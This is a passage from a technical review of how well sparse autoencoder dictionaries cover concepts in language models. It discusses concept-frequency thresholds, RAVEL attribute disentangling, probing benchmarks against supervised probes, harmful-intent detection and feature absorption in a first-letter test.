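Templeton and colleagues investigated what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that range from very common to very rare and have one-word names with few other common meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on either side.

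Elements that come up often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that come up rarely or never did not. The other categories showed the same tendency, with a similar threshold, and larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts. The three dictionaries also followed nearly the same curve once the frequencies were rescaled by the number of alive latents, meaning those that were not dead. If $f$ is the concept's frequency per token and $N$ is the number of alive latents, the result is roughly

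$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) \approx S\big(\log (f \times N)\big),$$

where $S$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. It passes one half where $f$ is slightly below $1/N$. In other words, a dictionary with a million alive latents has about an even chance of including a concept that occurs a little less than once in a million tokens.

Take a concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens, so that $f$ is 0.0000002.

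| Dictionary | Share of latents dead | Alive latents | $f \times N$ | Dedicated latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 0.2 | Probably not |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 0.5 | Probably not, but closer |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 2.4 | Probably |

A dictionary's total number of latents is a poor guide to how rare a concept it can cover. The largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only a little over four times as many alive latents, so it covers concepts about four times rarer.

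Covering rarer concepts takes both more latents and more training text. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens requires about a billion alive latents. Suppose a concept has to appear 100 times in the training text before the dictionary learns a latent for it. If the rarest concept covered occurs about once in $N$ tokens, the dictionary needs about $100N$ tokens of text, so the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of latents. Compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of training text. Reaching concepts ten times rarer would therefore take about a hundred times as much compute, if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

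Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold lies near $1/N$ because of Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection has a frequency of about $C/n$ for some constant $C$. If a dictionary had one latent for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency of $C/N$, which matches the observed threshold if $C$ is slightly below 1. Real dictionaries can have several latents for the same concept, so one with eleven latents for San Francisco has ten fewer for other things.

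It is also unclear whether dictionaries miss rare elements because those elements are rare in the model's training data or because they are rare in the dictionary's. The two sets of text were very similar, so an element that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the model's data is the cause, the model may never have formed a clear direction for the element, and no dictionary could find one. If it is the dictionary's data, the problem can easily be fixed by training the dictionary on text that mentions rare elements often. Training two dictionaries for the same model, one on ordinary text and one on chemistry, would help to separate these explanations. The answer also matters for a monitor, since examples of a model deceiving its users are presumably rare in ordinary text.

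### Where the count can go wrong

Looking at only the five strongest latents probably makes the count too low, because many more may be active and the strongest are not always the most informative. Templeton and colleagues saw this in another experiment, where the model read that John wants to be alone and had to say how John feels. The two latents that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for needing to be alone and one for sadness. When the team ranked latents by average activation instead, leaving out several that fire at the start of any text, the latent for needing to be alone still came first, but latents for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone" came second and third. In the test on named things, latents for a common surname or a word fragment could similarly take places in the top five.

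The prompt also presents each concept only by name, so a latent that responded only to the word "Rwanda" would pass the test. Many of the latents for countries did fire on descriptions of the country too.

Text search introduces errors in the frequencies, not the verdicts. The word "lead" is usually a verb, so the search makes the metal look much more common than it is. If the dictionary has no latent for the metal, it will look like an exception to the rule. The search also misses names that come right before a comma or a full stop. If it missed half of all mentions, the true frequencies would be twice as high as the measured ones, and a threshold measured at $0.8/N$ would really be at $1.6/N$. That is a small shift on a logarithmic scale, and it would affect all three dictionaries equally, so their curves would still coincide. The rule is best treated as correct to within a small factor.

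The number of alive latents is also uncertain, especially in the largest dictionary. A concept at that dictionary's threshold occurs about once in 12 million tokens, but the sample used to decide which latents were dead had only 10 million. If mentions are spread at random, such a sample has a 43% chance of containing none, and a latent that fired only on this concept would then be counted as dead. Some of the 65% counted as dead may therefore be latents for rare things, although most latents probably also fire weakly on other text.

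Finally, several broader latents may together specify a concept that has no latent of its own, as in the New York City example. The 60% figure therefore counts only dedicated latents, and is probably an undercount.

Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so people outside Anthropic cannot check the count directly. They could run the same three steps on an open model with public dictionaries, such as one of Google's Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

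### Changing one fact about a city

A latent for Paris shows that a dictionary can pick out Paris. It does not show whether the dictionary separates the things the model knows about Paris, such as its country, its continent and the language people speak there. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced a benchmark for this kind of separation. The name stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, and the benchmark covers five types of entity:

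| Entity type | Number | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

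Researchers generally keep only the entities and prompts for which the model already gives the right answer. They then look for a group of latents that carries one attribute, say the continent, and test it by transferring its values from one entity to another:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the strengths of the chosen latents on "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", and give the chosen latents on "Paris" the strengths they had on "Tokyo". All other latents keep their values.
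3. Decode the result, put it back into the model and read the answer. If the latents carry the continent, the model should now answer "Asia".
4. Make the same change in "People in Paris speak". If the latents carry only the continent, the model should still answer "French".

This is an interchange intervention. Unlike raising a latent to several times its maximum, it uses only strengths that the latents actually take on some input. For an attribute $A$, a base entity $E$ (Paris) and a source entity $E'$ (Tokyo), Huang and colleagues define

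$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\big[\text{answer} = A_{E'}\big], \qquad \text{Iso} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr\big[\text{answer} = B_{E}\big],$$

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes for that type of entity. Cause is the share of answers about the chosen attribute that change to the source's value, and Iso is the share of answers about other attributes that stay the same.

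A score of 0.5 is close to worthless because transferring either nothing or everything achieves about that. Transferring nothing leaves every other attribute intact but hardly ever changes the target, so Iso is 1 and Cause is near 0. Transferring everything reverses these values. In practice, both score slightly above 0.5 because two cities may happen to share a continent or a language.

A dictionary with exactly one latent for each city and no other relevant latents would get a perfect score on a list of cities. It would score only about 0.5 on RAVEL, because its latents could only be used to swap Paris for Tokyo completely or leave Paris unchanged. A dictionary can therefore cover entities very well but fail to cover their attributes.

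Some attributes may also be impossible to separate fully. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that starts placing Paris in Japan might reasonably place it in Asia too. Huang and colleagues accept that a perfect score may be impossible for some pairs of attributes, so it is important to know how well another method does on the same activations.

### Country and continent in GPT-2

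Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) made such a comparison in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. GPT-2 small is a weak model from 2019, so they put five solved examples in each prompt and kept only cities whose country and continent the model then got right. They also kept only cities whose names are a single token, to give the dictionaries the best chance. That left 40 cities, or 1,600 ordered pairs.

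They tested four public dictionaries: a TopK one from OpenAI, a standard one by Joseph Bloom, and two from Apollo Research, whose training also rewarded keeping the model's output unchanged. For each dictionary they trained a mask, a set of on/off switches that selects which latents to transfer. They did the same for the model's raw units as a baseline. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) as an upper reference. DAS uses labelled examples to rotate the space of activations until some axes carry one attribute and not the other.

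These are the percentages at layer 1 when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent. The last column gives the model's accuracy on the cities when it runs on the reconstruction with no transfer.

| Units | Country correct | Continent correct | Average | Accuracy after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| OpenAI dictionary | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
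| Raw units | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
| Apollo, second version | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |
| Apollo, first version | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Bloom dictionary | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |

Only the OpenAI dictionary did about as well as the raw units, though at layer 5 it scored two or three points lower. Its average was 73, but neither mask isolated a group of latents for one attribute alone. The mask for changing the country transferred about 70% of the active latents, and the continent usually came out wrong too. The mask for changing the continent transferred about a third, which left the country right 97% of the time but produced the intended continent only 49% of the time.

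Poor reconstruction explains part of the failure. If the model gets half the cities wrong after reconstruction, it cannot score well, whichever latents the mask picks. But reconstruction cannot explain all of the failure, because at layer 5 the Apollo dictionaries preserved over 80% of the model's answers about countries and still averaged only 44 when the country was the target. At layer 1, the second Apollo version got 1% of answers right after reconstruction alone but 86% of countries right after a transfer, and it is hard to see how both can be true of the same dictionary.

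The high score for DAS is the most informative result because it means that these activations contain separate directions for country and continent, which the dictionaries failed to isolate. However, Chaudhary and Geiger split the pairs at random, so the same 40 cities could appear in both training and testing. DAS may have partly learned those cities rather than the general attributes, although the masks for the dictionaries had the same advantage.

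### Newer dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues ran a larger version on Gemma-2-2B. It covered cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). They kept the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model was most accurate, then trained each mask on 7,000 examples and tested it on another 3,000. A combination of DAS and a mask scored 0.87.

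Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later ran this test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents. The average scores were 0.676 for Cause and 0.706 for Disentangle, which is a little over halfway from 0.5, a worthless score, to the 0.87 that supervised training achieved. The Disentangle score hardly changed between runs, so a difference of 0.004 between two dictionaries would be meaningful, but Cause was much noisier, and a difference in it would have to be 0.075. For some other benchmarks, Chanin also checked whether a high score goes with correct latents. He could not do this for RAVEL because it needs a real language model, and nobody knows the true features of one.

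The mask has no fixed limit on how many latents it may transfer, so a good score does not require a dedicated latent or even a small group. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that changing a few important latents can be enough to change the answer, even when many others carry the concept. A high Cause score therefore does not show that the mask includes every latent that carries the attribute.

They also found that scores tended to rise with L0, the number of active latents per token, and were best above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. They suspect that when only a few latents can be active, each has to combine several concepts. If so, the sparsity that makes a dictionary readable also makes it harder to change one fact at a time. Among dictionaries with 65,000 latents and L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka dictionaries did best.

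Later attempts to improve dictionaries have had mixed effects on RAVEL scores. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the input, reports a Cause score of 0.6, about double that of other dictionaries at similar sparsity. The Gemma Scope dictionary's 0.676 is higher, but a difference in L0 or in the underlying model could explain that. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) describes a training penalty that reduces splitting and absorption compared with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary but leaves RAVEL scores about the same. Reducing splitting and absorption is apparently not enough on its own to separate an entity's attributes. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717, averaged over five training runs, for a dictionary trained on rescaled activations from Gemma-2-2B. This is close to the Gemma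 Scope figure.

More training data does not reliably help either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found no steady rise in RAVEL scores. This is compatible with the rule that rarer concepts need more data, because RAVEL probably includes few concepts that are even close to rare enough for a dictionary to miss. It keeps the entities the model knows best, and its attributes, such as country and gender, come up constantly.

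*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a separate benchmark, had a similar result to the GPT-2 study. It used interventions on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, in models that included Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Latents were no better than raw units at locating the variables the models used, and DAS was again the best method. This extends the finding beyond one old model and 40 cities, though the tasks concern steps in a calculation more than facts about named things.

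Making a dictionary larger may improve one kind of coverage while worsening the other. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with more alive latents should cover rarer cities and elements. But when Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, most designs, with the exception of Matryoshka dictionaries, scored worse on measures of how well they separate concepts. They suspect that feature splitting is the cause. A larger dictionary might therefore gain a latent for one more London borough while spreading "country" over more latents.

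## How do single latents compare with supervised probes on labelled text?

A text search can find most mentions of Paris, but it would miss some texts with a negative tone or a harmful purpose, so researchers need labelled texts to test a dictionary for concepts like these. They can then compare how well a single latent and a supervised probe trained on the same activations predict the labels. The latent usually does worse, though the dictionary is not always the cause.

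### The best latent for each of 61 datasets

Gao and colleagues introduced this kind of test for dictionaries with their 61 labelled datasets. The score for each dataset is the lowest loss that a logistic probe on any single latent's value $z_i$ achieves:

$$\text{probe loss} = \min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if a text has the property and 0 if it does not, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the probe gives a high probability to the correct label. If half the texts have the property, a probe that always gives a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69.

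The probe uses each latent's value before the TopK step sets most values to zero. A latent can therefore score well partly because of texts that have the property but on which it never fires, if its values there are reliably higher than on texts without the property. This makes the test more lenient than the F1 rule with a cut-off at zero, which counts only firings.

Some of the 61 properties could plausibly have their own latent, such as whether a person is a journalist or whether a text is in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. But several datasets come from multiple-choice science questions and moral judgements, and it is not obvious that a good dictionary should have one latent for "correct answer" or "just".

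In GPT-2 small, larger dictionaries generally had a lower probe loss. Letting more latents fire on each input helped up to a point, but the loss was worse with 512 active latents, which is close to the 768 entries in each activation. At that level, many latents fired on a large share of all inputs. TopK dictionaries generally beat ReLU ones at the same sparsity, and both did much better than the model's raw units. Latents from later layers had better probe scores, while those from earlier layers were easier to explain as simple token patterns.

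Gao and colleagues also found that scores for the GPT-4 dictionaries kept improving during dictionary training, even though that training never used the labels. In the largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, those that did well on these tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens. Anyone who tested that dictionary too early could have mistaken unfinished training for a lack of coverage.

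### Probes that use only a few latents

Sparse probing is slightly older than the probe loss. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used it on the neurons of seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to look for more than 100 features in ten categories. Karvonen and colleagues later made it one of the eight measures in their benchmark for dictionaries. Their version works as follows:

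1. Run each text through the model and the dictionary, and average each latent's strength over the tokens of the text.
2. For each latent, compare the mean strength on texts with the concept, $\bar z_i^{+}$, with the mean on texts without it, $\bar z_i^{-}$, and keep the $k$ latents with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression on those $k$ latents and measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen.

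They ran this with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 5 on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The tasks were to recognise professions in short biographies, product categories and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code from GitHub, and the topics of news articles. Each task had 4,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing, each cut to 128 tokens. They removed the first 150 characters of each code file as a crude way to leave out licence notices.

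Ranking latents by the difference in means is fast, but it can pick the wrong one. Suppose latent A fires with strength 10 on 30% of the positive texts, latent B fires with strength 2 on all of them, and neither fires on any negative text. The difference in means is 3 for A and 2 for B, so the procedure keeps A. If half the texts are positive, A classifies 65% of all texts correctly, while B would classify every text correctly. The dictionary therefore gets a poor score at $k=1$ despite containing a perfect latent. Gao and colleagues avoid this by fitting a probe to every latent.

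On Gemma-2-2B, every dictionary that Karvonen and colleagues trained scored well above the 0.65 accuracy that the same procedure reached on the model's raw units. Scores varied little across dictionary designs, sizes and levels of sparsity. Matryoshka dictionaries scored highest in the usual range of L0. But the best single-latent scores overall came from ReLU dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, although ReLU was the weakest design on most other measures.

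The narrow range is probably due in part to the choice of concepts on the list. French, Python and sports news are presumably common in the text used to train the dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts get latents first. If so, even a small dictionary would have latents for most of these categories, and testing on them would show little about what a larger dictionary adds.

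Karvonen and colleagues found a clearer effect from raising $k$. Going from 1 to 5 substantially increased the dictionaries' lead over principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. This suggests that a dictionary often spreads the information for one of these labels over several latents.

### A larger test with stronger baselines

Raw units and principal components are weak baselines. In practice, someone who wants to detect a concept would train the best probe they could on the full activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether dictionaries offer anything beyond such a probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, some deliberately hard, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether one sentence implies another and whether an athlete plays basketball. They used the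 activation at the last token of each text, mostly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. The dictionary probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by the difference in means. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the dictionary probes added. If the dictionary probes were useful, adding them should have raised the test scores. Choosing on validation data matters because, with many dictionaries to try, one may do best on the test data by luck.

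Researchers expected sparse dictionaries to help most when labels were few or unreliable. If a latent already represents the concept, a probe trained on the latents only has to find it, while an ordinary probe trained on the model's activations has to learn a direction from scratch.

| Setting | What changed | Effect of the dictionary probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
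| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two settings, they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels, or without the change in the inputs, would be a poor guide to the best method. In the settings where the probes competed for selection, dictionary probes were sometimes selected on as many as 40 datasets but then did no better on the test data.

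These results bear only indirectly on coverage. If the best latent for a concept has an AUROC of 0.97 and logistic regression reaches 0.98, the dictionary scores lower but still has an excellent latent for the concept and would pass almost any containment criterion. Kantamneni and colleagues also argue that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so the lack of one does not prove that the features are wrong. However, the dictionary probes could use up to 128 latents, and those with more latents tended to score higher, so a probe restricted to a single latent would probably have done worse than the table suggests.

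A weak baseline can also make dictionaries look better than they are. Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for dictionary probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the share on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed both the dictionary probes and the baselines to use either the last token or the whole text. The dictionary probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

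Across eight sparse dictionary designs published between 2023 and 2024, all trained on Gemma-2-2B, newer designs had slightly higher probe scores, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### What a single good latent may have learned

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked at the best individual latent for each dataset, which is closer to a test of coverage. One latent in a dictionary of about 131,000 recognised mentions of the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on the same texts translated into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Whether the dictionary covers "living room" depends on whether the listed concept is the room or the English phrase, and an English test set cannot distinguish the two.

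Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, though its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. AUROC can also mislead. On a dataset of headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.782, but its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation. It may have picked up an accidental regularity in the headlines, so its score is not good evidence that the dictionary has a latent for the Obama years.

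One latent distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. A logistic regression probe had learned the same pattern, and it responded most strongly to punctuation when run on 2.8 million tokens of other text. A latent that matches a probe's score may therefore, like the probe, fail to capture the concept.

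### Scores on the same datasets in 2026

Researchers have continued to use the 113 datasets. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used them to check a new design called ConSDL, which finds the latents' strengths by solving an optimisation problem for each input instead of using an encoder. They built it to make dictionaries agree more closely across random seeds, and wanted to know whether this came at a cost in sparse probing. All the dictionaries had 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128. These are the average AUROCs:

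| Design | Pythia-160M, one latent | Pythia-160M, five latents | GPT-2 small, one latent | GPT-2 small, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| TopK | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Matryoshka | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| MP-SAE | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| iSAE | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| ConSDL | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

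Apart from MP-SAE, the designs perform about equally well, as they do in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues. TopK and BatchTopK, two of the older designs, do as well as any newer one. The averages hardly changed across three seeds, though the individual latents may have differed.

The table has no score for a probe on the full activation, so it does not show how much the latents miss. Both models are also small and weak. Karvonen and colleagues found that Pythia-160M gave quite different patterns from Gemma-2-2B on tests with labelled concepts, and suspected that Pythia represents things like professions less robustly. An AUROC of 0.73 could come from a dictionary that lacks many of the concepts or from a model that never learned them.

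Calculating coverage requires the score for each task, because the same average can correspond to different levels of coverage. Suppose one latent per task gives an average AUROC of 0.75, and the threshold for coverage is 0.8. If half the tasks have a perfect latent and the other half have one at 0.5, the level of guessing, coverage is 50%. If every task has a latent at exactly 0.75, coverage is zero.

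### Lists taken from the dictionary's own labels

All these lists came from datasets that existed independently of any dictionary. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, instead drew hundreds of varied concepts from the automatic descriptions of latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. A language model then wrote texts with and without each concept. The benchmark used these texts to compare ways of detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models and ways of steering the models towards them.

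This is a reasonable way to get a varied list for comparing methods, but it cannot measure how much the dictionary covers. Let $D$ be the set of concepts for which the dictionary has latents, and $L$ the list. If the descriptions are accurate, every concept on the list comes from $D$, so

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|L \cap D|}{|L|} = \frac{|L|}{|L|} = 1.$$

When the concept list comes from a dictionary's own latent descriptions, the score doesn't depend on how many concepts the dictionary lacks, because a missing concept has no latent and so no description to put on the list. For example, one dictionary might have latents for 900 of the 1,000 concepts that matter to someone, and another for only 100. If each is tested on its own list of 50, both get full marks.

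Testing one dictionary on a list drawn from another would be more informative. If the weaker dictionary has 100 concepts, all of them among the stronger dictionary's 900, it should cover about 11% of a random list drawn from the stronger one. But that figure is relative to the stronger dictionary and does not account for the 100 concepts that both lack.

In *AxBench*, the latent whose description had supplied the concept had an average AUROC of only about 0.7. When Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the latent instead, the average rose to about 0.92. A direction computed as the difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.94. Most of the first method's shortfall therefore came from relying on the descriptions, because the same dictionaries usually had a latent that did much better. The remaining gap was small, but these concepts came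 from descriptions of latents, and the gap could be much larger for a list of concepts from elsewhere.

### Is the concept missing, or is the label a mixture?

When the best latent does much worse than a probe, the dictionary may lack the concept, or the label may cover several concepts, each with its own latent. Suppose a dataset labels requests as harmful or not, and the harmful ones are split equally among fraud, weapons, hacking and self-harm. The dictionary has a perfect latent for each kind of harm but none for harm in general. The best single latent then has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.63. A probe on the full activation can add the four directions together and score close to 1, so the dictionary fails by the single-latent rule even though it has a latent for every kind of harm in the dataset.

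Several further tests can help to tell the two situations apart.

| Test | Expected if the dictionary lacks the concept | Expected if the label is a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the dictionary's reconstruction | It does worse than on the original activations | It does about as well |
| Add latents to a sparse probe one at a time | Little improvement, or a slow rise from many unrelated latents | A few clear jumps, each from a latent that finds a different kind of positive |
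| Relabel the texts with narrower categories | The best latent stays poor for at least some of them | Each category has a good latent |

None of these is decisive alone. A single concept that feature splitting has divided among several latents will also show jumps, and whether to call "L" one concept or two is partly a choice. Absorption can lower a latent's recall while leaving the information in the reconstruction. A sparse probe with many latents can gain accuracy from words that are common in the dataset.

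A larger dictionary for the same model can also show what a smaller one lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the new latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In GPT-2 small, latents whose direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction.

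To use this in a coverage test, a researcher could find a latent in the larger dictionary that detects the missing concept and add it to the smaller one. If reconstruction improved, that would suggest the smaller dictionary lacks something. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary probably has the concept in another form. Leask and colleagues found many latents that made reconstruction worse, including some that resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. They also trained a small dictionary on the directions of a larger one's latents, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Einstein, like New York City, could therefore fail a single-latent test even when the dictionary has latents for the parts.

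The labels may be wrong. In the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on bad grammar but had an AUROC of only 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences that look ungrammatical but are labelled grammatical. They had three language models judge 1,000 sentences from the dataset, and the models' majority verdict disagreed with the label on 25%. An earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict.

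They then tested the classifiers against the majority's judgements. Over all the sentences, the single latent, a probe on 128 latents and ordinary logistic regression were about equally accurate. On the sentences where the dataset's labels appeared to be wrong, the single latent did best and logistic regression worst. The probes may have learned some of the dataset's mistakes, since they were trained on its labels and the latent was not. A latent can therefore score lower for disagreeing with a probe even when the latent is right. But logistic regression could also flag many of the mislabelled sentences, so finding such errors does not require a dictionary.

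### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into both problems when it tried to use dictionaries for a safety task. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on requests similar to the training data and on datasets of a different kind. The second test matters more for a monitor, because people who misuse a model will not limit themselves to requests like those its developers collected.

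A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect both on requests similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent could not fit even the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but it was clearly worse than the full-activation probe on unfamiliar ones.

If "harmful intent" is a mixture of many kinds of request, that would explain why about 20 latents are needed, but it would not explain all of the results. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction, where it could use every latent at once, and it too did significantly worse than the original probe on unfamiliar requests. The reconstruction had therefore lost some of the information that the original probe used. The original probe had not just learned a quirk of its training data, since it stayed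 accurate on the new datasets.

The gap was partly due to the dictionaries' training text. Ordinary web text contains few requests to a chatbot, and adding chat data to the training closed about half the gap. The other half remained after the team tried several ways of training on chat data. Partly because of these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

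## What does the first-letter test reveal?

In work first posted in 2024, Chanin and colleagues used the 26 letters of the alphabet as their concept list. A word's first letter is unambiguous, unlike the harmfulness of a request. A few lines of code can therefore label every token correctly, so a latent's mistakes can't be blamed on the labels. The model also has to learn the letters, because it receives each token as a single unit, not as a string of characters. Researchers can check whether it has learned them by prompting it. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B was good at naming the first letter of tokens of any length, though it got worse at spelling whole words as they grew longer.

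### A probe and a latent for each letter

Each prompt contains solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues recorded the activation at the unsolved word, here "dog", and trained one logistic regression probe per letter on these activations. For each probe, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction, then compared the probe and the latent on held-out words. They did this for all the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, which cover every layer of Gemma-2-2B at several levels of sparsity. Choosing the latents by sparse probing instead gave nearly identical results.

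None of the dictionaries matched the probes. At low L0, the latent for a letter rarely fired on words that started with a different letter, but it missed many that started with the right one. At high L0, it fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, so no single value suits the whole list. Uncommon letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries, while others did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50.

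The letter latents influence spelling. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and set another letter's latent to its usual strength on words that start with that letter. In the best dictionaries for layers 7 to 9, this shifted much of the model's probability to the new letter. Some words switched completely and others did not change at all, a split that the averages don't show. The unchanged words possibly stayed the same because the model was getting their first letter from somewhere else, so zeroing the letter latent removed nothing.

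### The missing S in "short"

For example, latent 6510 is a general latent for words that start with S (F1 0.81), from a layer-3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. On a prompt with a series of S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 does.

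To test whether the model uses the information about S that latent 1085 supplies, Chanin and colleagues switched off each latent in turn and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while none of the other latents lowered it by anywhere near 0.5.

That result has an innocent explanation. Perhaps the model simply needs to know which word it is reading before it can spell it. To rule this out, Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$, using the probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$ (scaled to length 1):

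$$\mathbf{d}' = \mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Because the cosine is only 0.12, removing the S component shortens the latent's direction by less than 1% and leaves nearly everything else about "short" in place. Switching off the altered latent had no significant effect on the spelling. The model had therefore been using the small S component.

### Why training rewards the gap

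The "short" latent has absorbed the letter, and the loss function gives it a reason to. Let $\mathbf{f}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{f}_2$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The second never occurs without the first. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of two-latent dictionaries in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

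| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2$ | $\mathbf{f}_1$ |
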